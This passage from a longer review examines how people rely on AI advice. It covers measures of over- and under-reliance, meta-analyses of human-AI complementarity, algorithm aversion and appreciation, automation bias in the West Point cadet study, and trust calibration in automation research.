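Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. Seven used a simulated AI. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed correct answer that participants could accept or reject, so the measures are hard to apply to a system that drafts a report.

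The reviewers also recorded whether experimenters' changes, such as adding an explanation or asking participants to think more, improved appropriate reliance. They counted seven positive results, five negative ones and six with no clear effect. The positive results came from second opinions, explanations that set out a logical argument, and designs that made participants put more effort into the decision. Harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI reduced appropriate reliance. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, nor did explanations based on similar examples or on the features of the case. Each count covers only a few results, from experiments with different tasks and measures, so the counts give little idea of how large any effect is.

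A design that reduces over-reliance may still make decisions less accurate. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Suppose a redesign turned reviewer B into reviewer A. The reviewer would give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 6 times instead of 10, and an experimenter who measured only over-reliance would report a success, even though accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%.

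### Wrong rate or wrong cases

Reviewers A and B differ mainly in how often they follow the AI, whereas C differs from both in which recommendations C follows. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) devised a method for separating faults in how often people follow an AI from faults in which recommendations they follow. They argue that the usual practice of judging each decision by its outcome leads to contradictions, as it does for reviewer A. A scores worse than the AI alone, which suggests that A should have followed it more. But A made 14 errors by ending up with the AI's wrong answer and only 11 by rejecting its right answer, so the usual practice would identify over-reliance as A's main fault.

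An outcome is also a poor guide to whether the choice was sensible. A radiologist who follows a tool that is right on 95% of similar scans has chosen well, even if the tool is wrong on this one. Guo and colleagues therefore want to judge a person's strategy, given what they could have known.

They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, and who has to choose between the two answers. Their method compares four scores, which are easy to work out for reviewer A:

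- The baseline is the better of always following the human and always following the AI, which is 80.
- The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would score by choosing case by case. If this decision-maker could settle every disagreement correctly, the score would be 58 + 22 + 12 = 92.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score for someone who switches exactly as often as the real person. A switched 17 times, and the best 17 switches would all be in cases where only the AI was right, for a score of 58 + 17 + 12 = 87.
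- The actual score is 75.

The two losses are then:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases. A loss of 1 equals the full gain over the baseline that perfect choices would bring, which is 12 points here.

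| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible score at this switching rate | 87 | 84 | 91 |
| Actual score | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Reliance loss | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

C has the smallest total loss, but B has a smaller discrimination loss than C despite being far worse at telling good advice from bad. B rejected the AI's advice only four times, so B could have gained at most four points by choosing better which cases to reject. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have no discrimination loss. Discrimination loss therefore measures the points lost at a given switching rate, and it is a poor measure of skill for anyone who nearly always or nearly never follows the AI.

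A reviewer could also reach the benchmark of 92% only if something in each case showed who was right. If nothing did, reviewers could expect to do no better than follow the AI every time and score 80%. The real ceiling is between 80% and 92%, and C's 85% suggests that the cases contain at least some clues.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people were that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained very little from the human answers, so the experiment was unlikely to show people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

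A study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues used questions from the US law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Such people need to know which questions the AI tends to get wrong, and a warning about its overall accuracy would help them little.

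In the remaining experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start. Similarly, the veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right.

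For these results, Guo and colleagues used the generous version of the benchmark, which probably exaggerates the discrimination loss because it counts errors that nobody could have foreseen as failures of discrimination. They report that their conclusions held with a more cautious version, which groups similar cases. The method cannot show whether a person who followed the AI on the wrong cases misjudged the AI or their own ability. It also does not suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on a figure between their own and the AI's.

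### How often people and AI do better together

Synergy, also called complementarity, occurs when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues use this as their test of appropriate reliance, so any combination of RAIR and RSR passes if the final accuracy is higher than both the person's and the AI's, as it is in C but not in B.

The test is easier to pass when the AI is weak. In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw explanations improved their accuracy from 53.9% to 56.3%, above the AI's 50%, so judging by these averages, they relied appropriately. Yet they accepted only 39% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake.

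*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. For every experiment, the papers reported how well the humans did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. In the table below, a positive g means that the combination did better than the alternative it is compared with.

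| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … when creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when the human alone was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
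| … when the AI alone was better than the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually performed better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the more accurate of the two working alone. This average does not show how often complementarity occurred, and results varied enormously between experiments. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but creative tasks did differ significantly from decisions. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

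In one set of experiments with the same design, people detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and the AI scored 73%, but together they scored 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and the AI scored 73%, but together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

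That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. Suppose a reviewer of the 100 cases has an RAIR of 0.5 and an RSR of 0.8, and so can tell good advice from bad to some extent but leans towards their own first answer. This reviewer would score 78.6%, slightly below the AI's 80%. If the numbers were swapped, so that only the human was right in 22 cases and only the AI in 12, the human would be the better of the two at 80%, and the same reviewer, with the same RAIR and RSR, would score 81.6%. A preference for one's own answer lowers accuracy much less when that answer is usually right than when it is usually wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' participants had this preference.

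The experiments may also not represent the ways people could work with AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task beforehand and gave each part to the human or the AI. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but they produced only four results, so the confidence interval is wide (−0.42 to 0.87). Vaccaro and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias and argue that any such bias would favour studies in which people and AI did well together.

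*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that the losses belong to an older generation of AI. However, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the 2024 meta-analysis, again found that people did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53) but that the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The loss looks larger than before, although the two confidence intervals overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI working alone, so most of the research behind the 0.53 figure could not show whether the human improved on the AI or made its results worse.

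## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People working with an AI often score lower than the AI would alone, and one possible reason is that they reject good advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a term they use for at least three kinds of behaviour. Some people dislike algorithms in general and would rather have a doctor than a program read their scan, whatever the program's record. Others are willing to use an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. Others discount an algorithm's advice, giving it some weight, but less than it deserves or less than they would give the same advice from a person.

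A radiologist can show one kind of aversion without the others. One who likes the head-scan tool may stop using it after an embarrassing false alarm, while another may follow it despite disliking it because the hospital's figures are good. So an experiment that finds one kind of aversion is poor evidence for the others.

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when people think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person. Automation bias concerns whether the person checks the advice. A radiologist who gives a tool's opinion more weight than a colleague's shows appreciation, and is right to do so if the tool is more accurate. Accepting the tool's flag without looking properly at the scan is automation bias, even if the flag is correct.

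### Abandoning a model after it errs

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five forecasting experiments. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about real former students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model also predicted these rankings from the same facts.

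Before the main task, one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. Another group made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

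In the experiments with this task, participants' forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's. But people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. They also had less confidence in it, averaging 2.49 out of 5 among those who saw only the model's results, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing human mistakes had a much smaller effect, significantly lowering confidence in the human forecasts in only one of the four experiments that tested this.

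The result also held when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which their average error was nearly twice the model's. It held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments with a comparison group, even those who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its forecasts.

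Participants who had seen no forecasts from the model had more confidence in it than in the human forecasts, so the group did not start out disliking algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly found that people abandoned the model after seeing it make an error. They also note that some people rejected it without having seen it fail.

### Letting people change the forecast

Three years later, the same researchers tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants were told that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they chose whether to use the model without having seen any of its forecasts. Of those who had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32% chose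 the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In an experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. People also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. With a limit of 2 percentiles, the average adjustment was 1.33.

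The adjustments themselves did little for accuracy. In the second round of a further experiment, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 18.2 for those who chose the unaltered model and 24.5 for those who chose to forecast alone. So the benefit of control came from getting people to use the model, and there was no sign that they knew which forecasts to correct.

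In the first round of that experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each person a forecasting method. People who had to use the model's forecasts unaltered became less satisfied and less confident after learning their score. People who could adjust the forecasts barely changed their opinion, although they had performed slightly worse. The researchers count this tolerance of error as a benefit, which it is when the model is good, but a little control might also keep people relying on a bad model for too long. These experiments did not test that possibility, because both models were better than the participants.

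An alternative to giving people control over a model's predictions is to show them how the model works. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two remedies in a study of 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. Half saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions. Some participants had to either accept the model's predictions unchanged or not use them, some could adjust them by up to 50 bikes, and some could use them freely.

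Being able to adjust the predictions raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. The share was 63.9% with the graphs and 60.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that control may do more than transparency to reduce aversion, but their sample was too small to settle this. Rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from their counts, are −11 to +18 percentage points for the graphs and +9 to +37 points for the adjustments, so they overlap considerably. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the graphs described the model in general rather than any particular prediction.

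### The opposite finding

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people prefer algorithmic advice to advice from other people. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw some advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same kind of numerical advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other people. The weight of advice, which is 1 when a person adopts the advice completely, averaged about 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Participants showed the same preference when they forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction.

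Logg and colleagues' findings conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 result much less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in people when they had not seen its results. Only Dietvorst and colleagues tested what happens after people see the algorithm make a mistake.

The alternative to the algorithm also differed. It was other people's opinion in the weight-guessing experiment and the participant's own judgement in most of the 2015 experiments. When Logg and her colleagues let people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. People are probably also less likely to favour an algorithm over a human expert than over a group of strangers. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people gave more weight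 to human experts than to statistical forecasts.

The studies also differed in how participants could respond to the advice. Someone who gives a second estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, but the 2015 participants had to stake their whole bonus on either the model or the human forecaster. In the 2018 experiments, people found a model much more attractive when they kept some control.

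The same person can both appreciate and discount an algorithm's advice. A weight of advice of 0.45 means that people stayed slightly closer to their own first guess than to the algorithm's answer. If the algorithm was much more accurate than they were, they gave it too little weight, even though they preferred its advice to other people's. Logg and her colleagues found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. Most overseers resemble these professionals more than the lay participants.

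### The kind of task and the person concerned

Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that participants trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, meaning open to personal opinion or intuition, than for tasks that seemed measurable. Participants became more willing to let an algorithm do a task when the researchers presented the task as more objective.

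In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that patients feared an AI would overlook what was special about them, a worry the researchers called uniqueness neglect. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the care was for somebody else, when the researchers described the care as personalised, or when the AI supported a human doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

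Ratings from the 2015 paper fit this account. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare people with the model on particular skills. Participants thought people were better at spotting exceptions and treating each case individually when the cases were business students, but saw no advantage for people on either skill when the cases were US states. People seem to doubt an algorithm's ability in these skills much more when it judges a person than when it judges a state's air traffic.

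Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined both ideas in the capability–personalization framework, which holds that people prefer AI to humans only if they think that AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. They tested it on 442 results from 163 studies, including all the 2015 and 2019 papers described above. Coders rated each context on both dimensions. The table shows the average preference for AI in a version of the analysis that splits the ratings at the median. The figures are Cohen's d, which like Hedges' g is in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive figure means that people preferred AI.

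| | Low need for personalization | High need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Higher perceived AI capability | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) | −0.36 (−0.53 to −0.20) |
| Lower perceived AI capability | −0.70 (−0.99 to −0.41) | −0.40 (−0.59 to −0.22) |

The average is positive only where the framework predicts it will be. This pattern held when Qin and colleagues removed outliers and when they dropped the weaker studies. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as an example of a task for which people prefer AI, and skin-cancer diagnosis as one for which they resist it even though AI performs as well as people.

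Half of the framework is close to a truism, since we would expect people to prefer the adviser they think is more capable. The effect of personalization is more informative. Results also vary widely within each cell of the table. If effects in the cell most favourable to algorithms follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of studies of that kind would still find aversion.

Qin and colleagues also had coders rate how analytical and how emotional each context was. Neither rating helped predict when people preferred AI, which is some evidence against the view that people mainly object to algorithms in emotional or intuitive tasks. This result does not refute Castelo and his co-authors, because "analytical" is not quite the same as "objective", and because Castelo's team changed how a single task looked instead of comparing different studies.

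Giving each context a single rating also hides disagreement between the people involved. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see the ranking of CVs as impersonal while an applicant sees it as very personal. The head-scan tool could produce the same disagreement, since a radiologist who reads scans all day may consider them routine, but a patient may see their own scan as personal.

### A small aversion that may be fading

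Averaged over all tasks, people rate AI slightly less favourably than humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect size of d = −0.21. If ratings of AI and ratings of humans each follow a bell curve, a person rating an AI will be less favourable than a person rating a human about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

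Robots provoked more negative reactions than AI assistants or plain algorithms. People also responded worse to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Zehnle and colleagues found that algorithm aversion shrank over two decades of experiments and came close to zero in the most recent years, especially in judgements of how competent AI is. It was also smaller in more realistic experiments, which suggests that some of the aversion in older studies came from how researchers studied it.

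*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), another meta-analysis, also found a small and decreasing reluctance, using 287 results. The two analyses probably share many of the same studies, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. An average near zero can also occur without indifference, because aversion in one kind of task can cancel out appreciation in another, as the table above shows. Most of this evidence concerns attitudes towards AI compared with humans, so it is not a good guide to how people react after seeing a system fail.

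### Automation bias and the West Point cadets

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when a radiologist treats a bleed that isn't there because the tool flagged one. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A long run of correct flags may therefore discourage checking, and the first conspicuous mistake may then lead the radiologist to reject the tool.

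Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether future army officers are especially prone to automation bias. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The instructions described its source as either extensively tested or still being tested.

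In the easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public had an estimated 18.2% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 8.3% for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that the cadets' training may be the reason.

The cadets followed less bad advice than the public did, but they also changed their answers only about half as often overall, so they may just have been more stubborn. Showing that the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad would require evidence that they took good advice as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and call this behaviour algorithm aversion.

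That figure is doubtful. The public sample had 702 people with five easier rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, or roughly 1,580 trials. This is close to the paper's total of 1,592, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed the participant's first answer. Someone who identified the plane correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. If so, the 45% aversion figure is a poor measure of how often people rejected good advice, and the similarity between the groups means little.

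Participants also showed no sign of disliking the AI as a source. The cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with the AI and 6.1% with the human analyst, and the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was significant. The cadets switched more often when the source was described as well tested (8.5%) than when it was not (4.6%), which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of justified confidence. Relying more on well-tested sources is generally sensible, but in this experiment those sources were no more likely to be right.

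Factors other than training could also explain the difference between the groups. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were mostly men, all attended one American academy, and did much better in the practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%). The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but not for the three-year gap or for other ways in which people who choose a military career may differ from the public.

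### Is it a mistake to reject the algorithm?

The subtitle of the 2015 paper says that people avoid algorithms "erroneously". A particular person does so only if the algorithm is better on average, the person has evidence that it is, and the case at hand is typical of the cases on which it is better.

The claim about averages has good support in forecasting. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which algorithms were about 10% more accurate than people. In their own experiments, the model always outperformed the participants. But a third option, besides relying on the person or the model alone, is for the person to use the model. In the bike-rental experiment, 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Some were no doubt lucky, since each person made only 20 predictions.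 Still, Bohlen and colleagues point out that departing from a model's advice does not always indicate aversion.

Not all participants had evidence that the model forecast better than they did. Those who saw only the model's mistakes had nothing to compare them with. In the first 2015 experiment, 90 people saw both the model's forecasts and their own, but 29 of them did not see the model do better, so it was reasonable for those 29 to bet on themselves.

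The larger airline experiment, with 1,036 people, is harder to excuse. Participants estimated how well they and the model would do at ranking the 50 states:

| Average estimate | Had seen no forecasts | Had seen both sets | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts by the model, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Perfect forecasts by the participant, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
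| Participant's average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People began with far too much confidence in the model, so losing some of it was a correction. Under Bayesian updating, how much a single error should lower confidence depends on what the person expected beforehand. People overcorrected on the model's average error, estimating it at 6.5 ranks when it was about 4.3. On average they still believed, correctly, that the model was better than they were on both measures, yet they were less likely to choose it than people who had seen nothing.

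Some participants therefore bet against their own beliefs. Among people who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Seeing the model err caused this drop of 8 percentage points. But 37% of those who had never seen it err also bet on themselves, so most of these bets must have another cause.

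Participants may have wanted to make the forecast themselves. Choosing the human forecast cost about 20 cents on average in this experiment, and a person could rationally pay that for a more interesting task. A radiologist could not justify the same choice this way, because the patient would bear the consequences.

The remaining premise, that the case is typical, was reasonable in these experiments. Participants saw the same facts as the model, about students or states chosen at random, so they had no special reason to expect it to fail on the next one. Overseers often know something that the system does not. Paul Meehl, who thought that formulas usually beat clinicians, gave the standard example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, which people should override if they know he has just broken his leg. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a similar finding from supply-chain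 companies, where experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced error but small ones did not help. The experts presumably made large adjustments when they had important information and small ones out of habit.

People see "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overriding an algorithm, too often. In a study by Longoni and her co-authors, patients worried that an AI would miss what was special about their own case, but did not worry about this for other people. This isn't conclusive, because patients know more about themselves than about others. But whether an AI suits a patient doesn't depend on who is judging, so the patients' worry about themselves and their lack of worry about others can't both be right.

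Aversion is therefore clearly a mistake for someone who wants accuracy, has seen the algorithm do better, and has no information about the case that the algorithm lacks. Many participants in the 2015 experiments met these conditions. A radiologist who has the patient's notes may not. To decide whether to override the tool, the radiologist would need to know whether the extra information relates to one of the tool's weaknesses.

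### Reactions to a label or an error

Few of these experiments tested whether people knew when an algorithm was likely to be wrong. Logg and her colleagues measured how people respond to a label giving the source of advice, and Dietvorst and colleagues measured how people respond to a visible error. Their participants estimated how many states the model would rank perfectly, but not which ones. Bohlen and colleagues showed people how their model worked but did not check whether anyone had understood the graphs. Kahn and colleagues' two quiz questions were about AI in general, and knowing the answers would not help anyone predict when the aircraft-recognition system would be wrong.

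The closest thing to a test of case-by-case judgement is in a footnote to the 2015 paper. In all five experiments, participants saw the model's forecast after each final forecast of their own and guessed which of the two was closer to the truth. Those guesses could show whether people recognise the cases a model gets wrong, but Dietvorst and colleagues called the measure exploratory and did not discuss the results.

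## Trust and its calibration

Participants in the algorithm aversion experiments who saw a model make mistakes came away expecting less of it. Trust researchers study where such expectations come from, how well they match the system, and how much they influence what people do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. For example, a radiologist's trust in an AI tool matters when a scan is ambiguous and a wrong answer would hurt the patient, but the radiologist doesn't need to trust the tool's flag when a bleed is already obvious.

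### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and disposition

Before 2004, some researchers defined trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and others defined it as the risky position a person ends up in after acting. Lee and See arranged these ideas in a sequence. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. For example, a radiologist may trust an AI tool and intend to use it, but skip it in an emergency because the scan takes too long to load. A researcher who treated use as a measure of trust would wrongly conclude that this radiologist distrusts the tool.

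How much a person trusts a system can differ from how trustworthy the system is. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025) distinguishes the cues a system provides about its quality from the user's perception of them. A radiologist has little reason to trust an excellent tool that displays only a flag, and may trust a poor tool more than it deserves because its screen is polished.

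People also differ in how readily they trust machines in general, which matters most when they know little about the particular system. Alarcon and Capiola describe a related set of beliefs, the perfect automation schema. People who hold it expect a lot of machines and think a machine should be abandoned once it errs. They would behave much like the participants who gave up on Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting model, although those experiments did not measure these beliefs.

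Trusting people are not necessarily careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, but one surprising result does not establish this.

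### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people can base their trust. They took the names for these kinds from earlier work by Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray.

- Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. For the head-scan tool, this could be the share of bleeds it caught in this hospital last year.
- Process is how the system works, for example that the tool reacts to small bright patches.
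- Purpose is why its designers built it. If they built the tool for adults, a child's scan falls outside its intended use.

People can infer one basis of trust from another, such as how a tool will perform from how it works. A radiologist who knows that the tool reacts to bright patches can expect false alarms from calcium deposits before seeing any. Trust based only on performance tends to be fragile, because someone who knows only the tool's record cannot tell whether a failure is an isolated slip or a sign of a more serious problem.

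The evidence for this comes largely from research on trust between people, where purpose means another person's motives and loyalty. A machine has no loyalty, so Lee and See use its designers' intentions instead. That seems reasonable for a tool with one stated use, but it is less clear what purpose a radiologist should attribute to a general-purpose chatbot.

Lee and See also doubt that people form trust mainly by weighing evidence. People follow rules of thumb, listen to what others say about a system, and react emotionally when it surprises them. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. A colleague's mistaken praise could therefore raise a radiologist's trust in the head-scan tool even if the tool had not changed.

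### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Suppose the head-scan tool is right in 95% of routine cases, which make up 80% of the workload, and in 60% of unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. In a hypothetical example, four radiologists are each right 75% of the time without the tool, on both kinds of case, and follow the tool whenever they expect it to be right more often.

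| | Expects on routine cases | Expects on unusual cases | Average expectation | Follows the tool on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 88% | 88% | 88% | all cases | 88% |
| Ben | 90% | 80% | 88% | all cases | 88% |
| Clara | 95% | 60% | 88% | routine cases | 91% |
| David | 70% | 35% | 63% | no cases | 75% |

Only Clara does better than the tool. Anna is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution. She overestimates the tool by 28 percentage points on unusual cases and underestimates it by 7 on routine ones. Ben has some resolution, but too little to change any of his decisions. David knows exactly how much worse the tool gets on unusual cases, but he expects so little of it overall that he never uses it.

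Clara gains only three points, partly because unusual cases are rare. She still accepts the tool's wrong answers on 5% of routine cases, or four in every hundred scans overall, and she can't use her expectations to identify which four. The calculation also assumes that she can recognise unusual cases.

Specificity concerns what a person's trust refers to. Suppose the tool also estimates the volume of a bleed, but badly. A radiologist with high functional specificity trusts the flags and doubts the volumes, while one with low functional specificity has a single level of trust for the whole tool. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the tool's capability changes. If unusual cases rose to half the workload for a month, the tool's overall accuracy would fall to 77.5%. Anna would have to notice the fall and lower her expectation, but Clara could keep hers because she already has separate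 expectations for each kind of case.

People may keep trusting a system after it fails. Lee and See recount that when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

In the late 1980s, the psychologist Bonnie Muir began applying ideas about trust between people to machines. She and Moray tested these ideas in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could control equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Their article *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments in which operators rated their trust in the automation as they worked.

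The operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component, so the operators' trust showed some functional specificity. They used the automation they trusted and monitored it less. Less monitoring saves attention if the trust is well founded, but makes misplaced trust harder to discover.

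Muir had predicted that operators would first judge whether the automation was predictable, then come to see it as dependable, and only later have faith in it. She and Moray found the reverse order. According to Lee and See, this happened because the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before experiencing its performance. The result may not be robust. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. The three bases are probably more useful as kinds of information than as stages that everyone passes through.

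John Lee used a similar plant for the four experiments in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their manual control. Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that operators generally used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and otherwise took manual control. Pak et al. (2017) summarise the finding more cautiously in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, writing that people whose self-confidence exceeds their trust often forgo the automation.

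The same level of trust can therefore lead to opposite decisions. Suppose Anna, who expects the tool to be right 88% of the time, came to believe that she herself was right 95% of the time. She would stop using the tool although her trust in it had not changed, and her accuracy would fall from 88% to 75%. Correcting her view of the tool would not help, because she is mistaken about her own accuracy.

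A later experiment in the same kind of plant suggests that trust matters more when people delegate to a machine than to another person. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000) let operators hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. Trust was more closely related to handing over the pump when operators thought they were dealing with automation. This may be because people feel they share responsibility with a human colleague but remain solely responsible for what a machine does.

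### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

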